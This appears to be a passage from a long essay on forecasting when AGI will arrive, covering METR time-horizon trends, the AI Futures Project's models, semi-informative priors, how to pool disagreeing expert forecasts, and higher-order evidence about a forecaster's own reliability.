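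In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best AI then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. She chose a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. One doubling every 89 days would have implied over 100 hours. Her range allowed reasonably for error around the long-run trend, but it gave little weight to the possibility that that faster trend was right.

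### Where the decades come from

The simulated 80% interval is about two years wide, while many published timelines span decades. Most of the difference comes from structural uncertainty. A forecaster may doubt that the trend will continue, that 2,000 hours is enough, or that the horizon measures what matters.

METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off, because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish a logistic forecast, but it also means that the early data can't rule out a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a way of training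 AI by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If the time horizon kept doubling every 89 days for one more year and then doubled once a year, it would reach 2,000 hours in 3.9 years instead of 1.7.

Doublings may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trends since 2023 and 2024 both begin with AIs in that easy stretch, so they may overstate how fast AI can improve on longer tasks. But that stretch can't explain all of the speedup. Above it, the horizon rose from about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, released about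 a year later, which is one doubling roughly every 100 days.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that there is no scale of AI ability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, so whether progress looks exponential depends on what we measure.

The level required for the milestone matters less than one might expect. The table uses the same growth rate for horizons at 50% and 80% success because METR reports very similar trends for both. The 80% horizon starts at 3.1 hours, METR's figure for the Mythos preview.

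| Requirement | Doublings needed | Years at 89 days | Years at 196 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success on a month's work | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% success on a year's work | 7.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 80% success on a year's work | 9.3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 80% success on three years' work | 10.9 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 50% success on a century's work | 13.6 | 3.3 | 7.3 |

If the milestone requires a century's work instead of a year's, it arrives only 1.6 to 3.6 years later under exponential growth. Uncertainty about the required horizon can widen a forecast to decades only if growth slows or if no horizon, however long, would be enough.

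The measure's omissions are therefore especially important. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear goals that a computer can check, and they need little background knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

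In November 2026, METR published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and others that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. If a milestone requires this ability as well as long software tasks, it won't be reached until AI systems can do both, and forecasters can't extrapolate a trend in this ability from a score of zero.

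Data from OpenAI also suggest a slower forecast. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through these figures puts the 50% horizon at about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 in October, so it doubled about every five months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours about four years after October 2026. The curve uses only two data points for each month, from tasks the researchers chose, but the result supports Naam's view that benchmark trends give dates too early for real work.

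### Weighing several stories

A forecaster can include structural uncertainty by giving each account of AI progress its own distribution and a weight. Each simulation run then starts by picking an account at random according to the weights. The first interval here comes from the simulation above, and the other numbers are invented. Each distribution is normal on a log scale.

| Account of AI progress | Weight | 80% interval, years away |
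| --- | --- | --- |
| The trend continues and the horizon is a good guide | 60% | 1.6–3.6 |
| The trend slows, or real work lags far behind | 25% | 5–19 |
| AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet | 15% | 14–112 |
| Weighted mix | 100% | 1.7–30 |

The mix is about 28 years wide, although its median is only 3.2 years away. If the forecaster moved half the weight on the slower accounts to the trend, making the weights 80%, 15% and 5%, the interval would shrink to 1.6–12 years, almost entirely because the late end would come 18 years closer. METR's measurements provide little evidence on whether the slower accounts should get 20% of the weight or 40%, so the width depends largely on the forecaster's own judgment.

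Cotra built an influential forecast this way in 2020. According to the Longterm Wiki, she used "biological anchors", which are estimates of how much computation it would take to match what produced the human brain. She combined several hypotheses about the amount needed and forecast when that much computing power would become available. Her anchors mattered because forecasters then had few direct measurements of AI doing long tasks. They are now mainly of historical interest, but forecasters still have to decide how to weight competing hypotheses.

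### How the AI Futures Project sets its widths

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's horizon but gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 196 days and each later one takes 10% less. Seven doublings then take 2.8 years instead of 3.8. More strikingly, infinitely many doublings take only

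196 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,960 days, or 5.4 years.

In such a run, the milestone arrives within 5.4 years even if it requires a horizon of a million years. The choice of curve has removed the right tail, and adding uncertainty about the required horizon can't restore it.

The pseudonymous critic titotal (2025) criticized the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. According to a response, *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the criticism was that this curve lacked justification. The response's author had already run the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero. Lifland checked titotal's article for errors and released an updated model before the article was published. In titotal's view, the update improved on some of the problems but left most in place.

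The model's developers replied that even a flawed model is worth publishing if it is the least bad one available, because others can then see the reasoning, criticize it and build on it. That is a good reason to publish a model but not to trust its width, because even the least bad model may leave out most of the ways its forecast could fail. If it does, anyone using it has to widen the forecast to account for them.

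The evidence for superexponential growth is mixed. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 better than a hyperbola did, which counts against it. The trend has since been faster than its long-run average, which is consistent with superexponential growth but also, so far, with a one-time speedup. The argument for superexponential growth is that someone who can finish a one-year project may need few new skills to finish a two-year one.

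The group's newer model forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It uses METR's horizon to estimate how much *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) this would take. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

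To compare the two changes, we can assume a constant trend from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and count 2,000 hours as a year. The shorter doubling time then brings the milestone about 18 months closer, and the lower requirement brings it another 6 months closer. The group's model is more complicated, so these figures don't explain its forecast exactly. But they show how a forecaster's impression of an AI system can become a model input, so that someone who wasn't impressed by Opus 4.6 could get a later date from the same model.

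By August, the group had two more ways to estimate the compute needed, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges two large weaknesses in the old method, which are that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, and that people who disagree about superexponential growth can get vastly different dates. With the new methods, the group felt "somewhat more confident".

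Less than three months later, METR estimated Anthropic's speedup, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from that estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

A result this unlikely suggests that the model was too narrow or had its centre in the wrong place, though one surprise isn't enough to tell which. METR's estimate might also be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a measured speedup of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier comparison period. Outsiders can't easily judge the estimate because Anthropic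 redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

The group updated its forecast by keeping the old model and discarding the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. It compared the result with several simpler extrapolations. The table gives the resulting dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
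| --- | --- |
| Existing model, keeping runs with a 1.7-times speedup | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speedup that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered median also moved later when the authors required runs to have a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026, since that implied slower growth. Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it works poorly when the model gave that evidence a low probability. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs reach a speedup of 1.7 times, and these have the most extreme inputs. If the model's structure is wrong, they may match the speedup for the wrong reasons. The authors looked into why their model had underpredicted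 the speedup and reached no strong conclusions.

The dates in the table span about 16 months, which is a poor estimate of the forecast's width because the methods share some data and assumptions and could all be wrong together. The forecasters also publish separate "all-things-considered" forecasts that also reflect their own judgment. Their judgment can account for problems that the model omits, but readers can't rerun it to see how much width it added or removed. Zvi notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date dramatically, and he advises readers to prepare as well for the possibility that superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027.

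### Starting from ignorance

Someone who distrusts all these trends could ask how likely AGI would look to a person who knew almost nothing about the technology. Davidson (2021) took this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. A *prior* is a probability held before considering the detailed evidence, and his is "semi-informative" because it uses a few facts, such as how long people have tried to build AGI without success.

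As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the basic version treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses the year in which the trials began and the probability f that the first one would succeed. She also chooses a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower her estimate. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

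P(next year) = 1 / (1/f + n)

If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2). The Open Philanthropy report finds severe problems with applying Laplace's rule to AGI. One is that it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of trying.

Suppose the trials began after 1956, the year of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name, and f is 1/300. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370, or 0.27%. Writing N for 1/f + n, the chance that all of the next m years fail is

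(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + m − 2)/(N + m − 1) = (N − 1)/(N + m − 1)

The chance of arrival within m years is therefore m/(N + m − 1). For the ten years to 2036, it is 10/379, or 2.6%.

The same formula gives the whole timeline. This table shows how it depends on the two choices.

| Trials began after | First-trial probability | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
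| 1956 | 1/2 | 8 years | 71 years | 639 years |
| 1956 | 1/100 | 19 years | 169 years | 1,521 years |
| 1956 | 1/300 | 41 years | 369 years | 3,321 years |
| 2012 | 1/2 | 2 years | 15 years | 135 years |
| 2012 | 1/300 | 35 years | 313 years | 2,817 years |

Starting in 2012, around the beginning of the deep learning boom, makes the timeline with f = 1/2 almost five times narrower. It makes little difference with f = 1/300, because 56 fewer failures are a smaller change relative to a 1/f of 300. In every row, the 90% quantile is 81 times as far away as the 10% quantile. With one virtual success, the start date and first-trial probability affect the width in years but not that ratio.

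Much of this width comes from assuming that AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is small, even a forecaster who knew it exactly would have a 90% quantile about 22 times as far away as her 10% quantile. Not knowing the chance raises the ratio to 81.

Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research or computing power instead of by calendar time. When either grows quickly, each year contains more trials, so AGI is more likely to arrive soon. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

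A critic might reply that this prior only looks neutral. One reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* says that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a probability, and calls the result useless. Research in 1957 wasn't a complete attempt to build AGI that failed the way a coin toss fails to come up heads. It also contributed to later research, so it is odd to count it only as evidence that AGI is hard.

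In a comment on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader suggests another way to start from ignorance, which is to treat ourselves as randomly chosen from everyone who ever wonders when AI will arrive. If the number of such people grows exponentially until AGI, about half of them live during the last doubling. If that doubling takes five years, the median is five years away, compared with 369 years in the table. Both methods are meant to assume very little, but their medians differ because one method counts years and the other counts people.

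Davidson chooses his inputs using common sense and comparisons with other kinds of events, and doesn't present them as neutral. He sometimes checks whether the resulting chance of AGI by a given year seems reasonable, and can revise the inputs if it doesn't. This guards against absurd results, but it also means the width partly reflects what already seemed plausible to him, so the prior isn't independent support for a wide forecast.

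## How much should disagreement among experts widen a forecast?

Ord has a reason for a wide timeline that doesn't depend on any model or prior. In his Forethought essay, he argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution because experts keep disagreeing. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Very smart, well-informed people still disagree about AI timelines, even though they have all responded to new evidence.
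2. A forecaster has no special reason to think she is the best judge among them. If she and another expert are equally good judges, the other one sees more clearly half the time.
3. Many of these people come from different fields, and no one person can properly assess all their evidence and rules of thumb.
4. A narrow forecast gives almost no probability to dates that some of them think likely, so it treats them as almost certainly wrong.
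5. Her distribution should therefore cover their views as well as her own.

As an example, Ord shows 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot. He thinks a forecaster "could do a lot worse" than adopt a mixture of the three.

Disagreement among experts is a good reason for someone who is nearly certain of a date to widen her forecast. How much wider it should be depends on how much of the disagreement is real and on how she combines the experts' views.

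### Do the experts disagree about the same event?

The three forecasts from 2023 answer the same question, so the differences between them are real disagreement. But when Ord contrasts short timelines with long ones, he compares Amodei's dates for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things with Erdil's median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both men could be right if companies took many years to hand over their remote jobs to AI. In that case, a forecaster who widened her timeline to cover both dates would be treating the time between two milestones as uncertainty about one of them. Ord warns readers to check that they are comparing the same version of these concepts.

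Experts who answer the same survey question may interpret it differently. LEAP's 2025 white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that the survey actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will choose "rapid". Another is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it. Both answer 23%, though they disagree about AI. Two experts who agree about AI could also give different answers because they read the question differently. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

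### Two ways to combine forecasts

Suppose an early forecaster's timeline is a normal distribution centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and a late forecaster's is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 8. A reader who trusts them equally can form a linear pool, which is what Ord means by a mixture. Its variance has two parts:

variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance between their means

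The average variance is (16 + 64)/2 = 40. Each mean is 6.5 years from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 6.5² = 42.25. The total is 82.25, which makes the standard deviation 9.1 years. Slightly more than half of the variance comes from disagreement.

The reader could instead average the two forecasters' quantiles, taking the date halfway between their 10% quantiles, the date halfway between their medians, and so on. If both forecasts are normal distributions, the result is also normal, and its centre and standard deviation are the averages of theirs, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains. Here the standard deviation is (4 + 8)/2 = 6.0 years.

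| Method | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | mid-2038 | 2036 | 9.1 years | 2028–2052 |
| Quantile average | mid-2038 | mid-2038 | 6.0 years | 2031–2046 |

Disagreement adds nothing to the width of the quantile average. If the late forecaster moved her centre to 2100 and kept the same standard deviation, the quantile average would move later but still have a standard deviation of 6.0 years. So Ord's conclusion depends on pooling probabilities. Someone who accepted all his premises about disagreement but averaged quantiles would get a narrower forecast than the late forecaster's.

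### How much weight does each expert deserve?

Weighting the experts equally assumes they are equally good judges. The table shows how the early forecaster's timeline changes if she gives the late forecaster less than equal weight.

| Weight on the late forecaster | Standard deviation | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.0 years | 2027–2037 |
| 10% | 6.0 years | 2027–2040 |
| 25% | 7.7 years | 2027–2047 |
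| 50% | 9.1 years | 2028–2052 |

Going from 10% to 25% moves the late end of the interval by about seven years but barely changes the early end. Much of the interval's width therefore depends on a judgment about someone else's reliability.

There are reasons to give some experts less weight. Within months of the AI researchers' 2022 forecasts, ChatGPT had done several things sooner than they predicted, and 80,000 Hours notes that by the next year's survey their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved 13 years earlier. A forecaster who had seen the progress coming could reasonably trust these researchers less than herself. But in the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their long-run views, so a good record on benchmarks isn't much of a reason to ignore everyone who expects AGI late.

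Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few of these were statistically significant. If economists as a group knew of an obstacle that computer scientists had missed, the two groups' forecasts should differ more. Most of the disagreement is between people in the same field. They may still have different evidence, so a forecaster should take their views seriously, but she can't explain their disagreement by saying that experts in each field know about a different part of the problem.

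Someone who can't tell which expert is better has a good mathematical reason to average their forecasts. Suppose two experts name single dates, 2032 and 2045, and we score them by squared error. If AGI arrives in 2040, their losses are 64 and 25, an average of 44.5, while the midpoint's loss is 2.25. The difference, 42.25, is the same for any arrival date. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves a similar result for whole distributions under a family of scores that includes CRPS. The linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' distributions, beats the average score of its members by an amount that depends only on how much they disagree. It doesn't necessarily beat the best member, so someone with good evidence that she is the best won't be persuaded by this result.

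### When is each method better calibrated?

If one of the two forecasters has the right distribution and the reader has no idea which, she should believe the linear pool. Its 80% interval will contain the arrival date 80% of the time, while the quantile average's will contain it only about 57% of the time, because the quantile average concentrates probability on dates between the two forecasts.

But experts may disagree because each knows part of the answer. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040 plus three independent adjustments, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 years. A hardware expert knows one adjustment, a software expert knows another, and nobody knows the third. Each expert centres her forecast on 2040 plus the adjustment she knows. The other two remain uncertain, so her forecast has a standard deviation of √(36 + 36), or about 8.5 years, and is perfectly calibrated.

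| Forecast | Typical standard deviation | Coverage of 80% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either expert alone | 8.5 years | 80% |
| Linear pool of the two | 9.5 years | about 89% |
| Quantile average of the two | 8.5 years | about 86% |
| Someone who knows both adjustments | 6.0 years | 80% |

Both combined forecasts are too wide here, because averaging the experts' centres cancels some of their errors and neither method narrows the forecast to reflect this. The last row is a problem for Ord's argument because it shows that if the experts explained their reasons to each other, they could combine what they know and each hold a narrower forecast than before. In this example, disagreement is a sign that the experts have information to share, and widening the forecast is only second best to sharing it.

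*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which deals with forecasts of when something will happen, cites a general proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that a linear pool of two calibrated forecasts is too wide. Krüger shows that the excess width depends on how much the forecasts disagree. He also shows that averaging quantiles can give better calibration than a linear pool, but also fails to preserve the calibration of the individual forecasts.

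In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the methods using economists' distributions for growth and inflation from the Philadelphia Fed's survey. The quantile average did better than the linear pool where the pool was too wide, as expected, but also where the pool was too narrow. They suggest that the quantile average's shape can make up for its lack of width. In the example of the early and late forecasters, the quantile average puts about twice as much probability as the pool on the years around 2038, and it gets a better log score if AGI arrives between about 2034 and 2047.

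The result may not carry over to AI timelines. Economists forecasting next year's inflation look at much the same data, and actual inflation often falls within the range of their forecasts. Erdil and Lifland disagree about how well benchmarks track progress toward AGI. AGI may come soon if benchmarks are a good guide, but it may take decades if they aren't. A date between their two forecasts isn't obviously more likely than either one.

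*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that if individual forecasts are too narrow, their quantile average can be too narrow as well, and proposes a method whose results lie between the quantile average and the linear pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes adjusting the width of a linear pool after forming it, but someone has to choose the adjustment, and AI timelines have no past outcomes to estimate it from.

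For AI timelines, the linear pool seems the better default. The experts hold rival accounts of AI progress, many of them are probably too confident in their own, and the log score usually penalizes a forecast more for being too narrow than for being too wide. But someone who has worked through the arguments on both sides may be justified in giving a narrower forecast than the pool.

Reports of LEAP's results usually take the median of the experts' answers for each quantile, a method that also has some support. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that combining forecasts by medians gives better calibration than averaging probabilities when experts are independent and well calibrated. But AI experts read each other's work, and nobody has shown that their long-range forecasts are well calibrated, so the paper only weakly supports treating LEAP's published quartiles as a finished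 forecast.

### How much width does disagreement add in practice?

LEAP's forecasts give a rough answer. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles on many questions about AI. They fitted a distribution to each expert's answers, pooled the distributions and split the variance using the formula above. Across all questions, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

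If 49% of the pooled forecast's variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty, the pool's standard deviation is 1/√0.49, or about 1.43, times that of a typical expert. A typical panelist who fully accepted Ord's argument would therefore widen her forecast by a little over 40%. In forecasts of the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert's quartiles were 9% and 28%, while the pool's were 7.3% and 34.6%, so the pool's interquartile range was 44% wider than the median expert's.

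The split varies between questions. Experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the variance for the share of ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide in 2030, but only 41% for the share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2030 that will come from drugs discovered with AI. These figures also depend on the shape of the fitted distributions, because three quantiles don't determine the tails of an expert's forecast. In a footnote, Murphy and colleagues warn that their pool isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine the forecasts.

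Nobody seems to have published this split for AGI dates. If the factor of 1.43 held for the logarithm of the waiting time, a forecaster with a median of 10 years and an 80% interval of 5 to 20 years would widen the interval to about 4 to 27 years. That factor is smaller than the 1.6 to 2.8 by which ranges in the classic overconfidence studies were too narrow, so pooling forecasts from experts whose own ranges are too narrow can still produce a range that is too narrow.

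### Experts who have already deferred

Experts read one another and adjust their forecasts, but the arithmetic so far treats each published forecast as its author's own view. A forecaster who commented on Ord's essay gave maybe a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. These numbers are close to the forecaster's view before deferring to others. After deferring, the distribution is "a bit wider" and its median is later, though the chance of very early arrival is also higher. The forecaster doesn't think the change matters much, and says the two views are hard to separate because the first already draws on conversations with many people.

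The commenter usually states a forecast near their private view to avoid what they call deference cascades. Suppose one famous expert privately expects AGI around 2032, and four other experts privately expect it around 2045. If each of the four gives the famous expert's view half the weight in their published forecast, that view gets 60% of the weight in an equal pool of all five (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), instead of 20%. The pool's mean moves from 2042 to 2037, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

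Deference can also lead a reader to count disagreement twice. Suppose the early and late forecasters each give the other 25% weight before publishing. Their published standard deviations rise to 7.7 and 9.1 years, and their centres move closer together. An equal linear pool of the published forecasts is the same as before, with a standard deviation of 9.1 years, because the disagreement has only moved from the gap between the forecasts to their widths. But a reader who takes the published widths and adds the variance from the original gap between the centres, 42.25, will get a standard deviation of 10.7 years. Multiplying the early forecaster's published 7.7 years by 1.43 to account for expert disagreement gives 11.0 years.

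An expert can prevent both problems by publishing two forecasts, one based only on her own reading of the evidence and one that also takes account of other experts' views. Readers should pool forecasts of the first kind. They should use the second kind without widening it, because it already accounts for what other experts think.

### When agreement proves little

Agreement among experts is a poor reason to narrow a forecast when the experts share sources. Suppose ten experts all rely on one report whose error has a standard deviation of 6 years, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. Their central dates will have a standard deviation of only about 4 years, because the shared error moves them all together. A reader who assumed that the errors were independent would calculate that the average of the ten dates has an error with a standard deviation of 4/√10, or 1.3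 years. TheSD of that error is actually √(36 + 16/10), or 6.1 years, and adding more experts can't bring it below 6.

LEAP's question about work hours shows how one error can affect a whole panel. LEAP told respondents that generative AI had recently assisted 2% of American work hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. If the low starting figure pulled all the forecasts down, the error wouldn't show up as disagreement.

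The same applies to the six AI Futures authors, who all relied heavily on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup. If that estimate is too high, all six forecasts will probably be too early. The spread between experts therefore reflects only the errors they don't share, and a forecaster has to judge the shared errors separately.

### A wide forecast doesn't mean equal effort

Someone who accepts a wide timeline can still prepare more for some dates than for others. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society put more effort into preparing for AGI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for that. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone further and be acting as if AGI will come early. He wants some of them to take on slower projects, such as building a research field, which will help only if AGI comes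 late.

The forecaster who commented on his essay agrees that distributions should be wide but thinks most people should still focus on early dates. The forecaster argues that fewer people work on early scenarios, that these are easier to plan for because the world will be more like today's, and that the risks are greater if AGI comes soon. They also expect work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if AGI comes early. The objection they take most seriously is that efforts to make a good future better, rather than prevent a catastrophe, may achieve more if AGI comes late.

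This disagreement is about the value of work at different dates, and two people with identical timelines could have it. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. Suppose also that a project aimed at early arrival would do five times as much good if AGI came early as a project aimed at late arrival would do if AGI came late. The early project's expected value is 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late project, so the early project is better even though AGI will probably come late. If the early project would do only three times as much good, its expected value is 0.6 and the late project is better.

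## How can a forecaster tell ignorance from self-doubt?

Suppose Ruth and Owen publish the same AI timeline, with a median 10 years from now and an 80% interval of about 4 to 27 years. Ruth has studied the evidence and thinks it leaves all those dates open. Owen thinks the evidence points to arrival 7 to 14 years from now, but he doesn't trust his own reading, so he widened his interval.

The two forecasts will get the same score whatever happens, but Ruth and Owen should respond differently to news. Ruth could narrow her forecast after a new measurement of AI progress, while Owen could narrow his if a colleague checked his reasoning and found no mistakes, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

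The width of Ruth's forecast is right if the evidence is as thin as she thinks. Owen needs a good reason to distrust himself, and he also needs to know that widening his forecast around the same date is the right response, which it often isn't.

### Can facts about the forecaster change the forecast?

Philosophers call information about one's own reliability *higher-order evidence*. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that people can reach false conclusions because their evidence is limited, even if they reason flawlessly, or because they make mistakes in reasoning. Someone who becomes less sure of sunshine after reading an updated weather report had too little evidence, while someone who becomes less sure after learning that her forecasts are usually too sunny was misjudging the evidence she had. Ruth's forecast is wide because her evidence is limited, and Owen's is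 wide because he may have made a mistake.

Christensen argues that both should affect what people believe. In one of his examples, a volunteer learns that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell her that her coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, even though they feel normal. Christensen thinks she should become much less confident, even if she is in the other 20% and her reasoning was perfect. It would be unreasonable for her to bet heavily on her answer. If she had been working out a dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong to write the prescription without asking someone to check it.

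This is puzzling because the drug has nothing to do with bulls, and the facts in the puzzle still prove her answer. Christensen concludes that she has to set aside, or "bracket", reasons that are in fact conclusive. If she could still rely on them, she could argue that her answer is right, that people affected by the drug almost never get the right answer, and that she must therefore be immune. But people who are affected could make the same argument just as confidently. According to *More hope for conciliationism*, the difficulty is that she seems to ignore part of her evidence whether she revises her belief or keeps it.

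A forecaster whose ranges usually miss the outcome is in a similar position. She can't dismiss her record on the grounds that the evidence clearly points to 2034 this time, since it presumably looked just as clear the other times.

### Believing as much as your record supports

On one view, people's confidence should match how reliable they expect to be, so the volunteer should lower theirs to that level. Schoenfield (2015) calls this view *calibrationism* in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates it with a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only 50% of the time, so according to calibrationism she should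 be 50% confident that she has enough fuel.

The same rule applies to intervals. If 61% of Owen's past 80% intervals contained the answer, he should be 61% confident that his next one will. If his errors are normally distributed, he would have to make that interval 1.5 times as wide to reach 80%. But the rule doesn't determine where the other 39% should go. Aisha's question has only two possible answers, so whatever confidence she takes from one goes to the other. Owen could move probability to earlier dates, to later ones or to "never".

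The rule can also go wrong if a forecaster measures reliability carelessly. Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that the whole view relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose she correctly classifies 80% of the technologies that will arrive within two years and 80% of those that won't. If 50 of 1,000 technologies will arrive that soon, she correctly predicts 40 of them but wrongly predicts early arrival for 190 of the other 950. Her predictions of early arrival therefore have a 40/230, or about 17%, chance of being right.

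The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush avoids this mistake by asking how often events happen when the forecaster has given them a certain probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* sets out her argument.

1. A forecaster believes that an event has probability x.
2. Her record shows that when she gives probability x to an event of this sort, its objective probability is y.
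3. She should therefore think that the objective probability of this event is y.
4. People's confidence should match what they take the objective probability to be.
5. So her confidence should be y.

Her reading of the evidence still matters, because it determines which part of her record applies. The rule can also make her more confident. If events she gives a 70% chance happen 85% of the time, she should raise her 70% forecasts to 85%.

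Evidence about one's reliability can itself be uncertain, and *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to such cases. In a simple version, a forecaster says 90%, but her record suggests that events she gives 90% happen 70% of the time. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the record applies to the new question, and would otherwise trust her 90%, she should say 80%.

Correcting probabilities one at a time can also make them add up to something other than 100%. *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on the whole practice of correcting probabilities with such records. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of AGI within 10 years, 20% for the 10 years after that, and 20% for later or never. Her record suggests correcting the 60% to 50% and each 20% to 30%, but the corrected probabilities add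 up to 110%. Stretching her whole distribution avoids this because the result still adds up to 100%.

### Kelly's and Lasonen-Aarnio's objections

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that being rational would be too easy if higher-order evidence required people to set evidence aside. Someone could botch the original reasoning, adjust their confidence to match their record, and end up as rational as someone who got everything right. Christensen replies that the person who reasoned well at every step is still more rational overall.

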